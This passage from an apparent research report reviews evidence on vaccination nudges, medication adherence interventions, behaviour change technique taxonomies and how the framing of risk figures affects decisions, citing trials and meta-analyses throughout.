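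That is a gain of 11.7 points, nearly 40 times the gain among older people in the same season. One reason may be that most older Danes were already getting the shot, leaving fewer to reach. Another possibility is that many younger patients hadn't realized they were entitled to a free shot. If so, the letter worked mainly by informing them, and the psychology of its wording mattered less. We can't tell from the trial whether this is right, but it would explain why every version of the letter did well. The gains were also fairly similar across illnesses. Jensen, Johansen and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Nudges to Increase Influenza Vaccination in Immunocompromised Individuals*, found a gain of 13.3 points among people with weakened immune systems and 11.5 among the rest. *Electronic Nudge Letters to Increase Influenza Vaccination Uptake* reports a gain of 9.1 points for people with diabetes,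 with a letter containing a planning prompt among the two most effective.

The heart message, which had worked best in Denmark in 2022, did not raise vaccination rates in the United States. Bhatt, Berry and Parikh reported in 2025 on 3,668,428 members of the health system Kaiser Permanente, who got either a heart-focused email or the usual one, in up to two rounds. Among people who got the heart message at least once, 32.41% had a flu shot, compared with 32.60% of those who got only the usual emails. Kaiser Permanente's *Email reminders that the flu vaccine protects the heart* describes the difference as too small to matter clinically.

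The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Danish researchers compared a heart letter with no letter, while the Kaiser researchers compared a heart email with another email. Everyone in the Kaiser trial got a reminder, so it can't show whether reminders work, only that mentioning the heart didn't improve on an ordinary one. In the Danish trial of younger patients, the heart letter reached 39.8%, almost exactly the average for all six letters, so its first-place finish in 2022 may have been partly luck. The message might still suit some people better than others, since HCPLive (2024) reported a gain of 1.8% among Danish heart attack survivors.

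A rise in vaccination may not produce a visible gain in health. A later analysis of the first Danish trial, described by Respiratory Therapy, found that the letters had not improved clinical outcomes among older adults. The letters led to only about one extra vaccination per hundred people, so even a real health benefit would be hard to detect.

### Reaching the clinician as well

Nudges can also target clinicians as well as patients. In the BE IMMUNE trial, which Mehta, Waddell and Linn reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in January 2026, researchers randomly assigned primary care clinics in Philadelphia and Seattle to usual care or a package of nudges. The analysis covered 80,039 patients aged 50 or over at 47 clinics. Contagion's *Multicomponent Nudges Increase Influenza Immunization* (2026) describes the package. Patients got two texts before their visit, the second saying that a vaccine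 was reserved for them. Clinicians got a prepared vaccine order that they only had to sign or cancel, and a monthly email comparing their vaccination rate with their peers'.

With the package, 31.4% of patients got a flu shot during the visit, compared with 26.4% without it, a difference of 5.1 points before rounding. This is more than twice the average gain from texts alone at Penn and Geisinger, although the trials differed in other ways too. One of the researchers suggested to Penn Medicine, in *‘Nudging’ both patients and providers boosts flu vaccine numbers* (2026), that the prepared order had prompted doctors to talk to their patients about the vaccine. But the clinics got all the parts together, so the trial can't show which parts raised the vaccination rate.

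Penn Medicine's announcement says that patients were 28% more likely to get the shot, but 28% is the increase in the odds, which are the number of people who got the shot divided by the number who didn't. The odds rose from about 0.36 to 0.46. The chance of getting the shot rose by 5 percentage points, from 26.4% to 31.4%, which is a relative increase of about 19%.

Messages from a family's own clinic also helped in Australia. In *The AuTOMATIC trial* (2026), researchers texted parents whose children were due soon or overdue for routine vaccines. According to The Kids Research Institute Australia's *Simple SMS ‘nudge’ a powerful prompt for timely vaccination*, 10,000 families from 20 general practices took part, and every message type and timing the researchers tested helped. The Medical Republic reported in *SMS reminders boost timely vaccination in children* that on-time vaccination rose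 by 6%. Tom Snelling, one of the researchers, thought it mattered that the texts came from a source parents trusted.

If every version of a message helps, the choice of version can't be the main reason the messages work. A 2024 review of text-message reminders, summarized by The Communication Initiative, concluded that researchers have not established which content or timing is best.

The strongest evidence against this pattern comes from China. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *A cluster randomised trial of digital messaging nudges to improve influenza vaccination*, enrolled 2,011 parents of children aged 6 to 35 months at 36 community health centers. Some parents got no message and some got a standard one. Others got messages about either the benefits of vaccinating or the risks of not vaccinating, supported by either statistics or a story. Stories about the risks worked best, with 24.0%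 of children getting a flu shot, compared with 9.4% of children whose parents got no message. The effect was still present after five months. Statistics about the risks had a significant effect only in the first month. Standard messages and messages about benefits had no significant effect.

In this trial, the wording seems to have determined whether a message had a large effect or none. After adjustment, children in the most successful group were 2.5 times as likely to get the shot (plausible range 1.3 to 4.9). But the trial assigned whole health centers to each message, with about six centers per group, so a few unusual centers could have influenced the result. The finding deserves a larger trial, particularly because it concerns fear and storytelling, which a manipulator might also want to use.

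### The dispute over nudges in general

Vaccine messages are one kind of nudge, and researchers have argued about whether nudges work at all. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies, with over two million participants, of nudges affecting food, money, health and other choices. They found an average effect size, *d*, of 0.43, a little below the conventional mark for a moderate effect. They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency to publish studies that find an effect and leave out those that don't.

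Later that year, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a method designed to correct for this bias. Their estimate fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. They did not conclude that every nudge fails, because effects varied widely between studies and some nudges could work well even if the average was near zero. In another reply, Barnabas Szaszi and colleagues argued that there was no reason to expect large and consistent effects from such a mixed group of interventions. An average that combines default pension contributions with calorie labels is hard to interpret.

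Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of the problem by obtaining the full record of trials, including unpublished ones, from two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the rate of the target behavior by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The average was 8.7 points in comparable studies from academic journals. They attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication.

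The vaccine megastudies fit the lower figures. Their organizers fixed the analysis in advance and reported all the messages they analyzed, so publication bias can't have inflated the averages much. On the scale used by Mertens and Maier, the average gain was about *d* = 0.05 at Walmart and the gain at CVS was about 0.11. Both are within Maier's range and far below 0.43. These results suggest that reminders work but have small effects. They are also a reason to be cautious about large effects from single older studies, including the 11.7-point gain from default appointments.

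A language model trained on the whole literature would learn from many of the inflated results as well as the more reliable ones. If it treated the published effects as accurate, it would overestimate what nudges can do, much as the human forecasters did.

### Following through and changing minds

A message can raise vaccination by helping people get a vaccine they already intended to get, or by persuading people who didn't want it. The trials mostly count vaccinations, so they rarely show directly which occurred, but the evidence points mainly to people acting on intentions they already had.

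Most people in the trials were not opposed to vaccines. Everyone in the CVS study had completed a first course of COVID-19 vaccination, and the reminders had more effect on those who had already taken a booster. The patients at Penn and Geisinger had a doctor's appointment and had not opted out of texts from their clinic.

Messages that addressed people's doubts also added little. One CVS message offered a link to facts about boosters and a number to call with questions for a pharmacist. It had the smallest estimated effect of the eight, by a slim margin. In BE IMMUNE, researchers chose patients who seemed unlikely to get the shot and sent half of them interactive texts that let them pick a concern from a menu and get information tailored to it. These patients were no more likely to get the shot than those who received a standard reminder. Mehta and colleagues tested only automated replies,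 so a conversation with a person, or with a capable chatbot, might do better. Mehta told Contagion that nudges can help with hesitancy or inertia but typically won't work "if there is active resistance".

In a trial with 65,103 American children in the 2024–25 season, Stockwell, Stephens Shields and colleagues (2026) sent parents texts about the flu vaccine, the COVID-19 vaccine or both, or sent no texts. The flu texts raised flu vaccination by 2.5 percentage points. The COVID-19 texts raised COVID-19 vaccination by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and under 6% of children in any group got that vaccine by the end of the year. Texts about both vaccines did no better for COVID-19 than texts about that vaccine alone. More parents may have decided against the COVID-19 vaccine, leaving fewer who only needed a reminder, but the trial did not measure what parents thought.

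Even when a message changes what people intend, they may not act on it. *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* measured both intentions and behavior. In a group given an argument-based nudge, the share of people who intended to get vaccinated rose by 2.7 percentage points, while the share who got vaccinated rose by 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Research on motivational interviewing found a similar gap, where the amount of change talk in a session did not predict what people did later.

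Some results are harder to explain as people following through on existing intentions. In the second Danish trial, effects were larger among older people who had skipped the previous year's shot, although skipping a year is not the same as refusing. The Chinese stories are the best candidate for real persuasion, because an ordinary reminder had no significant effect on similar parents. It is unknown whether a frightening story changed parents' minds or only made vaccination feel urgent. A separate line of research covers how people react to the wording of risks, including statements about vaccine safety.

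Most of this literature is of limited use to someone who wants to manipulate people against their wishes. A persuader can learn from it to send a short, plain reminder from a source people trust, to send it twice, and to make the next step easy. This advice depends on the recipient having little against the idea and on the sender being the clinic or pharmacy that has the vaccine. It could still do harm, because people also half intend to buy things they don't need and a reminder or default would help a seller turn those intentions into sales, though marketers already know about both techniques.

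## What do adherence studies teach about changing habits?

A flu shot takes one visit a year, but a person with high blood pressure may need to take pills every day for decades. Researchers who study adherence to treatment therefore look at how to keep a behavior going as well as how to start it. Most of the patients they study have accepted a prescription, though some have doubts they never mention to the doctor.

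Chapman and Chan (2025), in *Medication nonadherence*, divide adherence into three stages: starting the drug, taking it as prescribed, and not stopping early. They estimate that about a fifth of patients never start. Of those who do, 30% to 50% don't take the drug as prescribed, and in some conditions 80% to 100% eventually stop. Rates vary widely even within one illness, from 12% to 89% in the 44 articles reviewed in *Psychological factors associated with medication non-adherence after kidney transplant* (2026).

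### How do researchers know who took the pills?

Some of this variation comes from how researchers measure adherence. The cheapest method is to ask patients, who can also explain why they missed doses. But people forget and want to look good. In an American study of pills that prevent HIV, urine tests contradicted 12% to 15% of the people who reported perfect adherence.

Researchers can measure adherence by counting the pills left in the bottle, but a patient can throw some away before the visit. Pharmacy refill records are cheap and cover whole populations, but they show only that someone collected the drug. Electronic caps are expensive but provide the most detail of these methods, recording the date and time of each opening. They don't show whether the patient swallowed the drug. Blood or urine tests come closer to showing that, but *Enhancing Therapy Adherence* (2025) describes them as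 invasive and costly.

Researchers then have to decide what share of doses a patient must take to count as adherent. Many use 80%, a threshold that goes back to early work on blood pressure drugs. A later review found thresholds from 46% to 92%.

Better adherence doesn't prove that a program improved anyone's health. In studies that Chapman and Chan cite, the odds of dying were a little over half as high for people who took their medication faithfully as for those who didn't, and the ratio was almost the same among people taking a placebo. A placebo contains no drug, so the likely explanation is that people who take their pills also look after themselves in other ways. To show that an adherence program is worth having, a trial needs to measure a health outcome, such as blood pressure or hospital stays, as well as adherence.

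### What helps people take their medicine?

In 2014, Nieuwlaat and colleagues reviewed 182 randomized trials for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, and judged 17 to be the most reliable. According to Cochrane's *Ways to help people follow prescribed medicines*, these 17 trials mostly tested elaborate programs in which pharmacists or other professionals gave continuing support. Only five improved both adherence and patients' health, and none did so by much. The reviewers found nothing that the five had in common.

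Newer reviews draw on more trials but have similar problems with quality. *Improving medication adherence in the community* (2025) collected 24 effective interventions from 15 earlier reviews and rated all 15 critically low in quality.

Simpler dosing requires the least effort from patients. *Strategies aiming to improve statin therapy adherence in older adults* (2024) describes one study of people aged 65 to 80 who needed two cholesterol drugs. Those who got both in a single pill were about twice as likely to have high adherence as those who took them separately. Crawshaw and McCleary (2025), in *Healthcare provider interventions to support medication adherence*, cite two reviews of reviews that also supported simpler dosing.

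Reminders seem to help with pills as well as vaccines. In *Medication adherence interventions that target subjects with adherence problems*, programs with prompts had an average effect size of 0.50, compared with 0.23 for programs without them. Programs that tied pill-taking to an existing habit, such as breakfast, averaged 0.57, compared with 0.22 for those that didn't. Both comparisons are between different trials, so other differences between the programs may explain part of the gap. The habit result is consistent with a month-long study that used electronic monitors, in which people who took diabetes pills twice a day missed fewer in the morning, perhaps because mornings have more of a routine.

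How a reminder arrives may matter too. *Effectiveness of eHealth Interventions in Improving Medication Adherence* (2024) reports effects of 0.65 for phone apps and 0.68 for telephone support among people with heart disease, both barely statistically significant. Text messages had an effect of 0.28, which was not significant.

Counseling has been disappointing when it has to fit into ordinary care. In *Consultation-based interventions to optimize medication adherence in primary care*, Callan, Scragg and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 trials, with 26,114 people, of programs that a clinic could realistically run, with no more than two contacts and an hour of staff time per patient. In type 2 diabetes the effect on adherence was 0.60, or about 13 more days of medication in every 100, but it fell to 0.32 and lost statistical significance when they left out the trials at high risk of bias. The effect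 was 0.22 for asthma and chronic lung disease, and only 0.03 for medication to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. They found no robust improvement in blood pressure, cholesterol, blood sugar, symptoms or hospital stays.

Some of this counseling is motivational interviewing. *A Systematic Review of Pharmacists Using Motivational Interviewing and Patient Outcomes* (2026) reports positive adherence results in 17 of 22 studies, though this count doesn't show how large the benefit was.

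Feedback means showing patients a record of the doses they have taken, often from an electronic cap or inhaler. Chapman and Chan cite a pooled analysis in which electronic monitoring greatly reduced missed doses, but patients' health did not always improve. Results were similar for two-way digital messaging, in which patients can reply to an automated system. *Influencing medication taking behaviors using automated two‐way digital communication* (2022) covers 34 studies that measured adherence. Of these, 19 found an improvement, but only four found a clear improvement in both adherence and health.

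Paying patients to take their medication has produced small or short-lived gains. *Improving medication adherence in type 2 diabetes* (2025) reports a pooled effect of 0.02 to 0.03, which is statistically significant but perhaps too small to matter. *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management* (2025) describes an American trial that paid some of its 805 patients for six months. The paid patients opened their electronic pill bottles more often than the control group, but at 12 months their cholesterol had changed no more than the control group's. They may have gone back to old habits when the payments stopped, or some may have opened the bottle without taking the pill.

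Paying patients to follow treatment also raises the question of whether following it is still their own decision. Priebe (2023) argues in *Financial incentives to improve adherence* that payments in mental health care are meant to help patients carry out a decision they have already made, not to influence whether they consent to treatment. This is a reasonable defense if the patient agreed freely, but someone who forgets a drug and someone who has quietly decided against it are offered the same payment.

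### A catalog of techniques

Reviewers of these trials often can't tell what the programs consisted of. One report mentions "tailored counselling" and another a "personalised action plan", which may or may not have been the same thing. In 2013, Susan Michie and colleagues published the Behavior Change Technique Taxonomy to give researchers a common vocabulary. The taxonomy defines a technique as the smallest part of a program that others can observe and repeat, and that could change behavior by itself.

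The taxonomy sorts 93 techniques into 16 groups, including goals and planning, feedback and monitoring, social support, reward and threat, identity, and covert learning. *Behaviour change techniques in brief interventions* lists all 16. Marques, Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *The Behaviour Change Technique Ontology* that more than 5,000 published studies have used the taxonomy.

For example, patients in Kekäle and colleagues' 2016 trial took cancer drugs by mouth at home. A nurse counseled them about the drug, and they also got a booklet, a video, a website and text message reminders. In *The effect of healthcare professional-implemented interventions on adherence to oral targeted therapy*, reviewers coded this program as using nine of the 93 techniques.

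One was "credible source", which means that someone the patient is likely to trust speaks in favor of the behavior. Another was "instruction on how to perform a behavior", such as explaining how and when to take a dose. A third was "problem solving", which means both identifying obstacles and finding ways around them. Coders who follow the taxonomy strictly don't use this label if a report mentions only the obstacles. The text reminders fit a fourth label, "prompts/cues".

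*Adherence to oral antineoplastic agents, an overview and meta-analysis* (2026) reports that the program had a clear benefit over the control group. But as with the package of nudges in BE IMMUNE, nobody can tell which of the nine techniques helped. The technique labels also leave out most of what a nurse would need to repeat the program, such as what to say to a patient who feels sick after every dose.

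Marques and colleagues have since expanded the taxonomy into an ontology of 281 techniques in 20 groups, with precisely defined terms and stated relationships between them. It is part of the larger Behaviour Change Intervention Ontology, which also has terms for who delivers a program, how, to whom, in what setting, and by what psychological mechanism it is supposed to work. Each term has its own identifier, so a computer can process a coded trial without interpreting the prose. When pairs of researchers used a slightly earlier version to label the same reports, their agreement was good, at about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

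The ontology turns scattered trials into a labeled, machine-readable list of ways to influence people. Its developers want AI to extract information from trial reports and predict how people will behave in new situations. *Behavioral Nudging With Generative AI for Content Development* (2024) draws on the older taxonomy in a case study of using generative AI to write health text messages. The ontology's labels could also help an AI developer find this material and remove it from training data.

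### Practical help and persuasion

A patient may skip a drug because they have doubts about it or because taking it is difficult. Crawshaw and McCleary describe a widely used approach, developed by Robert Horne and colleagues, that calls these perceptual and practical barriers. Fear of side effects is a perceptual barrier, and trouble fitting four daily doses around a night shift is a practical one. The two can overlap, since a person who doubts a drug may also be more likely to forget it.

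Techniques can be sorted in much the same way. Prompts, instructions, action planning, pillboxes and practical help from family make the behavior easier. Information about health consequences, endorsement by a credible source and appeals to fear target beliefs or emotions. Some techniques, such as problem solving, can do either, depending on the problem.

Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024) made the broadest comparison in *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*. They brought together pooled analyses of attempts to change many behaviors, from recycling to condom use, and reported average odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The last column below converts each ratio into a percentage, assuming half of people would have adopted the desired behavior without an intervention.

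| Target of the intervention | Kind | Average odds ratio | Share who act, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Psychological | 1.11 | 53% |
| Beliefs | Psychological | 1.43 | 59% |
| Emotions | Psychological | 1.60 | 62% |
| Monitoring and reminders | Practical | 1.90 | 66% |
| Attitude toward the behavior | Psychological | 2.09 | 68% |
| Material incentives | Reward | 2.47 | 71% |
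| Habits | Mostly practical | 2.65 | 73% |
| Access | Practical | 4.89 | 83% |

Practical help has the better record overall, and the pattern was similar for health behavior alone. But these averages come from different trials of different behaviors, so they aren't a direct comparison. The "access" row is especially mixed, since it covers both vaccination sites near people's homes and alcohol taxes meant to make drinking harder.

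Unlike interventions aimed at other psychological targets, those aimed at attitudes toward the behavior have a slightly higher average effect than reminders. Albarracín and colleagues include motivational interviewing in this group. They also note that these programs usually do several things at once, so little of the evidence isolates the effect of changing an attitude.

Calling any odds ratio below 1.44 negligible can mislead. The text reminders in the CVS vaccine megastudy raised the odds of getting a booster by a factor of only about 1.2, but they were well worth sending.

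In adherence research, simpler dosing, prompts and links to existing habits have some of the more encouraging results, while education alone does not. A Cochrane review of 50 studies of older people on several medicines, summarized in the NHS's *Interventions for improving medication‐taking ability and adherence in older adults*, found that behavioral programs might help, with or without education, but that the effect of education alone was uncertain. Yet education remains the most common component, appearing in 56% of the interventions in *Enhancing Medication Adherence in Older Adults*, a review of 128 studies. In the same review, 32% of interventions had a component aimed at attitudes and 3% used rewards.

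None of the 41 trials that Callan and colleagues reviewed tested purely practical help. Fifteen programs targeted only patients' perceptions, and 24 that combined this with practical help did no better than those 15. Practical help that a clinician can offer in a short conversation may be too slight to make a difference. The review left out cheaper prescriptions, combination pills and automated reminders, which change more of a patient's daily life.

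Changing patients' beliefs does little for adherence, even though beliefs and adherence are closely tied. Chapman and Chan report that patients' views of a drug's benefits and harms strongly influence whether they start it, take it properly and continue. But Albarracín and colleagues found that most psychological factors predict behavior better than interventions targeting them change it. A leaflet may not shift a belief that someone has held for years. People may also adjust what they say they believe to match what they already do, in which case a new belief wouldn't change their behavior much.

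Like the vaccine trials, this literature is most useful to a persuader whose target doesn't object. A chatbot could remind a patient, help plan a routine and talk through obstacles, but it could not make a prescription cheaper or combine two pills unless someone gave it the power to. *Medication non-adherence and its associated factors among heart failure patients in Africa* (2026) shows how much such obstacles can matter. The odds of non-adherence were about five times as high for patients without health insurance as for those with it.

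### Do the labels predict what works?

Researchers mostly can't yet predict a program's success from the catalogued techniques it uses, which suggests that the catalog doesn't capture the program's active ingredients. *Effective Behavior Change Techniques in Digital Health Interventions* (2023) describes a pooled analysis by Armitage and colleagues of nine trials of adherence apps. The apps roughly doubled the odds of adherence, but the techniques in them did not predict which apps worked better. In *Interventions for improving treatment adherence in young people with inflammatory bowel disease*, seven techniques, including goal setting and prompts, appeared in both successful and unsuccessful programs.

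Teo, Weinman and Yap (2024), in *Systematic Review Examining the Behavior Change Techniques in Medication Adherence Intervention Studies*, tried to identify which techniques help adherence programs for type 2 diabetes succeed. They coded 67 programs, of which 36 (54%) had improved at least one measure of adherence. Programs with practical social support succeeded 68% of the time, those with instruction 66%, and those with a credible source 58%. The figure for practical support represents 13 of 19 programs. The overall rate would give about 10, and a difference of three could easily be chance.

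Using more techniques did not guarantee success either. Most programs with five or seven techniques succeeded, but none with eight or nine did. The reviewers found no combination of techniques that distinguished the successful programs from the others.

*Effects of habit formation interventions on physical activity habit strength* (2023) found that programs with problem solving built stronger exercise habits, but only four programs used this technique. Most of the other techniques tested, including action planning, had no clear association with stronger habits.

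Defenders of the catalog reply that the trials are too badly reported to test it fairly. Coders can label only the techniques a report describes, and a label doesn't show how well staff delivered the technique. Only one of the 55 studies that Teo and colleagues reviewed reported how faithfully staff had followed the plan. Techniques may also work only when they match the patient's problem, since a reminder is little use to someone who has decided that the drug is harmful. Only four of the 67 programs identified each patient's barriers and fitted the support to them. Two of those four succeeded, but four programs are too few to show whether matching helps.

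The reply is plausible, and the larger ontology's terms for setting, delivery and mechanism are a sensible response to it. But if the reply is right, a technique's name leaves out much of what makes the technique work. A system trained on the catalog would learn many things to try but get little reliable guidance on which would change a particular patient's habits.

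## How does the wording of a risk change what people decide?

Patients often decide whether to take a drug after getting a number about risk from a doctor, a leaflet or an advertisement. Risk communication researchers study how people understand and react to such numbers. One of their best-supported findings is that two accurate descriptions of the same drug can lead people to different choices.

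### One drug, six descriptions

Suppose 2 in every 1,000 people like you will have a stroke in the next ten years, and a daily pill lowers that to 1 in 1,000. A doctor could say that the pill halves the risk. This is the relative risk reduction, the drop in risk divided by the original risk. The doctor could also say that the pill prevents one stroke per 1,000 people. This is the absolute risk reduction, the original risk minus the new one. Or the doctor could give the number needed to treat (NNT), which is 1 divided by the absolute reduction. Here the NNT is 1,000, so 1,000 people have to take the pill for ten years for one of them to avoid a stroke.

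All three statements are true, but "halves the risk" leaves out how big the risk was. As *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* points out, a treatment that cuts a risk from 10% to 5% halves it, and so does one that cuts it from 2% to 1%.

In *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) tested how much the description matters. They asked 2,978 online volunteers to imagine that they had high cholesterol and that their doctor had offered them a statin, a daily pill that would cost them $50 a month. The statin would lower their ten-year risk of heart disease from 6% to about 4.2%, a relative reduction of 30%. Each volunteer saw one of six descriptions of this benefit and decided whether to take the drug. The table applies each description to the stroke pill, and its last two columns show how volunteers responded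 to the statin version.

| Description | The stroke pill in these terms | Chose the statin | Rated their understanding 4 or 5 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk reduction | Cuts the risk by 50% | 74% | 78% |
| Absolute risk reduction | Cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points | 51% | 73% |
| Number needed to treat | 1,000 people take it for one to benefit | 55% | 76% |
| Event rates | The risk is 0.2% without it and 0.1% with it | 53% | 78% |
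| Tablets needed to take | 3.65 million tablets prevent one stroke | 55% | 75% |
| Natural frequencies | 2 in 1,000 people have a stroke without it, 1 in 1,000 with it | 52% | 86% |

About 20 percentage points more people chose the statin after reading the relative reduction than after reading any of the other descriptions, which all had similar results. This was true whatever people's priorities were. Before seeing any figures, the volunteers rated how much they would mind getting heart disease, paying for the pills and taking one every day. Carling and colleagues estimated that a volunteer with a fairly low score for wanting treatment (at the 25th percentile) had a 66% chance of choosing the statin after reading the relative reduction. A volunteer with a fairly high score (at the 75th percentile) had a 63% chance after reading one of the other descriptions. The description therefore affected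 the decision at least as much as a large difference in what people wanted.

The choice was hypothetical, and 63% of the volunteers had at least 17 years of education, so real patients may respond differently. But wording also affects doctors. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, researchers asked general practitioners to imagine being a 55-year-old woman deciding on a drug. When told the drug would cut her ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, 68% said they would take it. When told it would raise her chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, the same benefit, 18% said they would. The first group had to guess the original risk, so some may have reasoned well from a guess that was too high.

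*Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format* summarizes an earlier review by the same team, which found that people understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well and numbers needed to treat (NNTs) less well, but perceived relative reductions as larger and found them more persuasive. Absolute numbers don't guarantee understanding. In *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding*, Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024) found that most dentists misjudged a treatment's benefit in both formats.

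A relative reduction can be useful when it is similar across patients, because a doctor can apply the same figure to each of them. Root and Smeeth (2017), in *NNTs and NNHs*, explain that statins lower the risk of heart attacks and similar events by about 20% in people at very different levels of risk. For a patient with a ten-year risk of 1%, the benefit is 0.2 percentage points and the number needed to treat (NNT) is 500. For a patient with a risk of 20%, the benefit is 4 points and the NNT is 25. An NNT given without the patient's own risk can therefore mislead as much as a claim like "halves the risk".

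### Frequencies, pictures and words

Natural frequencies are counts of people, such as 15 out of 100 instead of 15%. They help most clearly when someone has to combine several numbers. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, a test detects 80% of cases, and 10% of healthy people also test positive. The chance that someone with a positive result has the disease is hard to see from these percentages. In counts, 10 of 1,000 people have the disease and 8 of those 10 test positive, along with 99 of the 990 healthy people. So 8 of the 107 people who test positive have the disease, or about 7%.

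*Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports that medical students solved 7% of Bayesian reasoning problems stated in probabilities and 45% of those stated in natural frequencies. The format may not matter for simpler information, since 245 readers in *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* understood a summary of medical evidence equally well with percentages or frequencies.

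The form of a frequency also matters. A writer can express the original stroke risk as 2 in 1,000 or as 1 in 500. In experiments by Pighin and colleagues (2023), people were less willing to take a gamble when the chance of losing was written as "1 in X" than when the same fraction had a larger numerator. The effect disappeared when one option was clearly the better bet. The "1 in X" form also makes risks harder to compare. When the pill lowers the stroke risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, the denominator gets larger even though the risk is smaller. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily when both rates are out of 10, 100 or 1,000.

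An icon array shows a risk as a grid of small figures, with the affected people in a different color. *Beyond Fracture Probability* reports that icon arrays help even people who are very bad with numbers. They can also reassure. *Narrative visualizations* cites a study by Fansher and colleagues that showed the risk of serious side effects from a COVID-19 vaccine as one dot among a million. People who saw it became less worried and more favorable toward vaccination. (The paper gives this risk as about 0.000001%, but one in a million is 0.0001%, so even specialists can slip with percentages.)

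Pictures can also make a small risk look large. An advertisement for the stroke pill could show two figures beside one and leave out the other 998 people. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues list such "foreground-only" arrays, along with anecdotes and the "1 in X" format, among those that change how people perceive a risk.

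People tend to overestimate risks when words replace numbers. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read only a verbal description of the side effects judged them more likely, and estimated their likelihood less accurately, than people who also got numbers. The difference was greatest for rare side effects. A leaflet that calls a side effect "uncommon" may therefore frighten more people than one that also gives the figure.

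Most of these studies measured what people understood or felt. Ancker and colleagues found far stronger evidence that formats change perceptions than that they change intentions or behavior.

### Gains, losses and fear

A doctor can also stress what a patient stands to gain or lose. "If you take this pill, you are more likely to stay well" is a gain frame. "If you don't take it, you are more likely to have a stroke" is a loss frame. People tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so one might expect the loss frame to persuade better.

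On average, framing a risk as a gain or a loss makes almost no difference to what people decide. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalyzed the data from many earlier reviews. In one of these, with 165 comparisons of gain and loss frames and 50,780 participants, the correlation between frame and persuasion was 0.016, practically zero. According to one theory, gain frames suit prevention, such as sunscreen, while loss frames suit detection, such as cancer screening. In a later version, the better frame depends on how risky the behavior itself seems, but the evidence for this is mixed.

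Fear appeals are messages that try to motivate people by describing a threat. A common theory is that frightened people will act if they see an effective step they can manage. If they see no such step, they may deal with the fear instead, by dismissing the danger or avoiding the subject. Under this theory, a leaflet about strokes would need to say where to get a free blood pressure check this week as well as what a stroke does.

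The pooled results fit this advice but don't prove the theory. O'Keefe and Hoeken give a correlation of 0.10 for making a threat stronger, and about 0.20 both for showing that the recommended action works and for showing that the reader can do it. These figures come from separate sets of studies, so they can't show whether fear backfires when no feasible action is available. Results for stronger threats also varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.40 to 0.55.

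Across 34 comparisons, messages with a story were slightly more persuasive than messages without one (effect size 0.07). In 16 comparisons of statistics with stories as evidence, neither was clearly better. The result of the Chinese vaccine trial, in which frightening stories worked best, therefore can't be treated as a general rule.

### Does the choice of message matter much?

O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at 30 such choices, including humor, metaphors, rhetorical questions and speaking speed. They drew on reviews covering 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The median correlation was 0.10, equivalent to a small *d* of about 0.2. Even this may be too high if researchers left weak results unpublished.

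The effects were also inconsistent. For each choice, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new, similar study would probably fall. In 28 of 30 cases, the interval included both positive and negative values, so a choice that helps on average could easily hurt the next time. Specifying the audience or the situation didn't help much, as the typical correlation was 0.07 under one specified condition and 0.06 under two.

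One of the two exceptions was including more evidence. The other was a sales trick called disrupt-then-reframe, in which the persuader briefly confuses people, for example by giving a price in pennies, and immediately adds a reason to say yes. It had the largest and most consistent effect of all (0.29), although only 14 comparisons with 1,106 people had tested it. Reminding people that they were free to refuse had a correlation of 0.18 and just missed being consistent.

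O'Keefe and Hoeken compared persuasive messages with each other rather than with no message, so they don't claim that such messages fail. They also don't claim that wording is irrelevant. They note that a small advantage can decide a close election, and they accept that researchers may not have found the right conditions yet. The typical study had 161 participants, while a reliable test for an effect of 0.10 needs about 780.

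Ma, Kieu and colleagues (2023), who pooled experiments on messages against vaping, are more optimistic, and members of the team replied to O'Keefe in *Can Extant Vaping Prevention Message Experiments Tell Us Something About What Works?*. Compared with control groups, people who saw the messages learned more about vaping (*d* = 0.37) and were slightly less inclined to vape (−0.09). This is evidence that the messages have some effect, which O'Keefe and Hoeken don't dispute, but it doesn't show that one message works better than another. People also rated the messages as much more effective (0.57) than the change in their intentions would suggest, so audience ratings are a poor way to choose a message.

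Combining an opinion with an action is a better candidate for a dependable rule. In two experiments by Yubo Zhou and Dolores Albarracín, social media posts about products persuaded most when they did this, as in "The car was good, and I bought it," according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *What Makes Messages Persuasive?*. Such posts may help readers imagine doing the same. We don't yet know whether this works as well for health, or whether it changes behavior.

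The 20-point gap in Carling's trial does not necessarily contradict these findings, because O'Keefe and Hoeken's 30 choices did not include relative versus absolute risk. Most of those choices, such as whether to use a metaphor or a rhetorical question, don't change the facts the reader gets, but "cuts the risk by 50%" can leave out a fact they need. We should expect wording to have a larger effect when it changes what people know.

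### The CDC's two statements on autism

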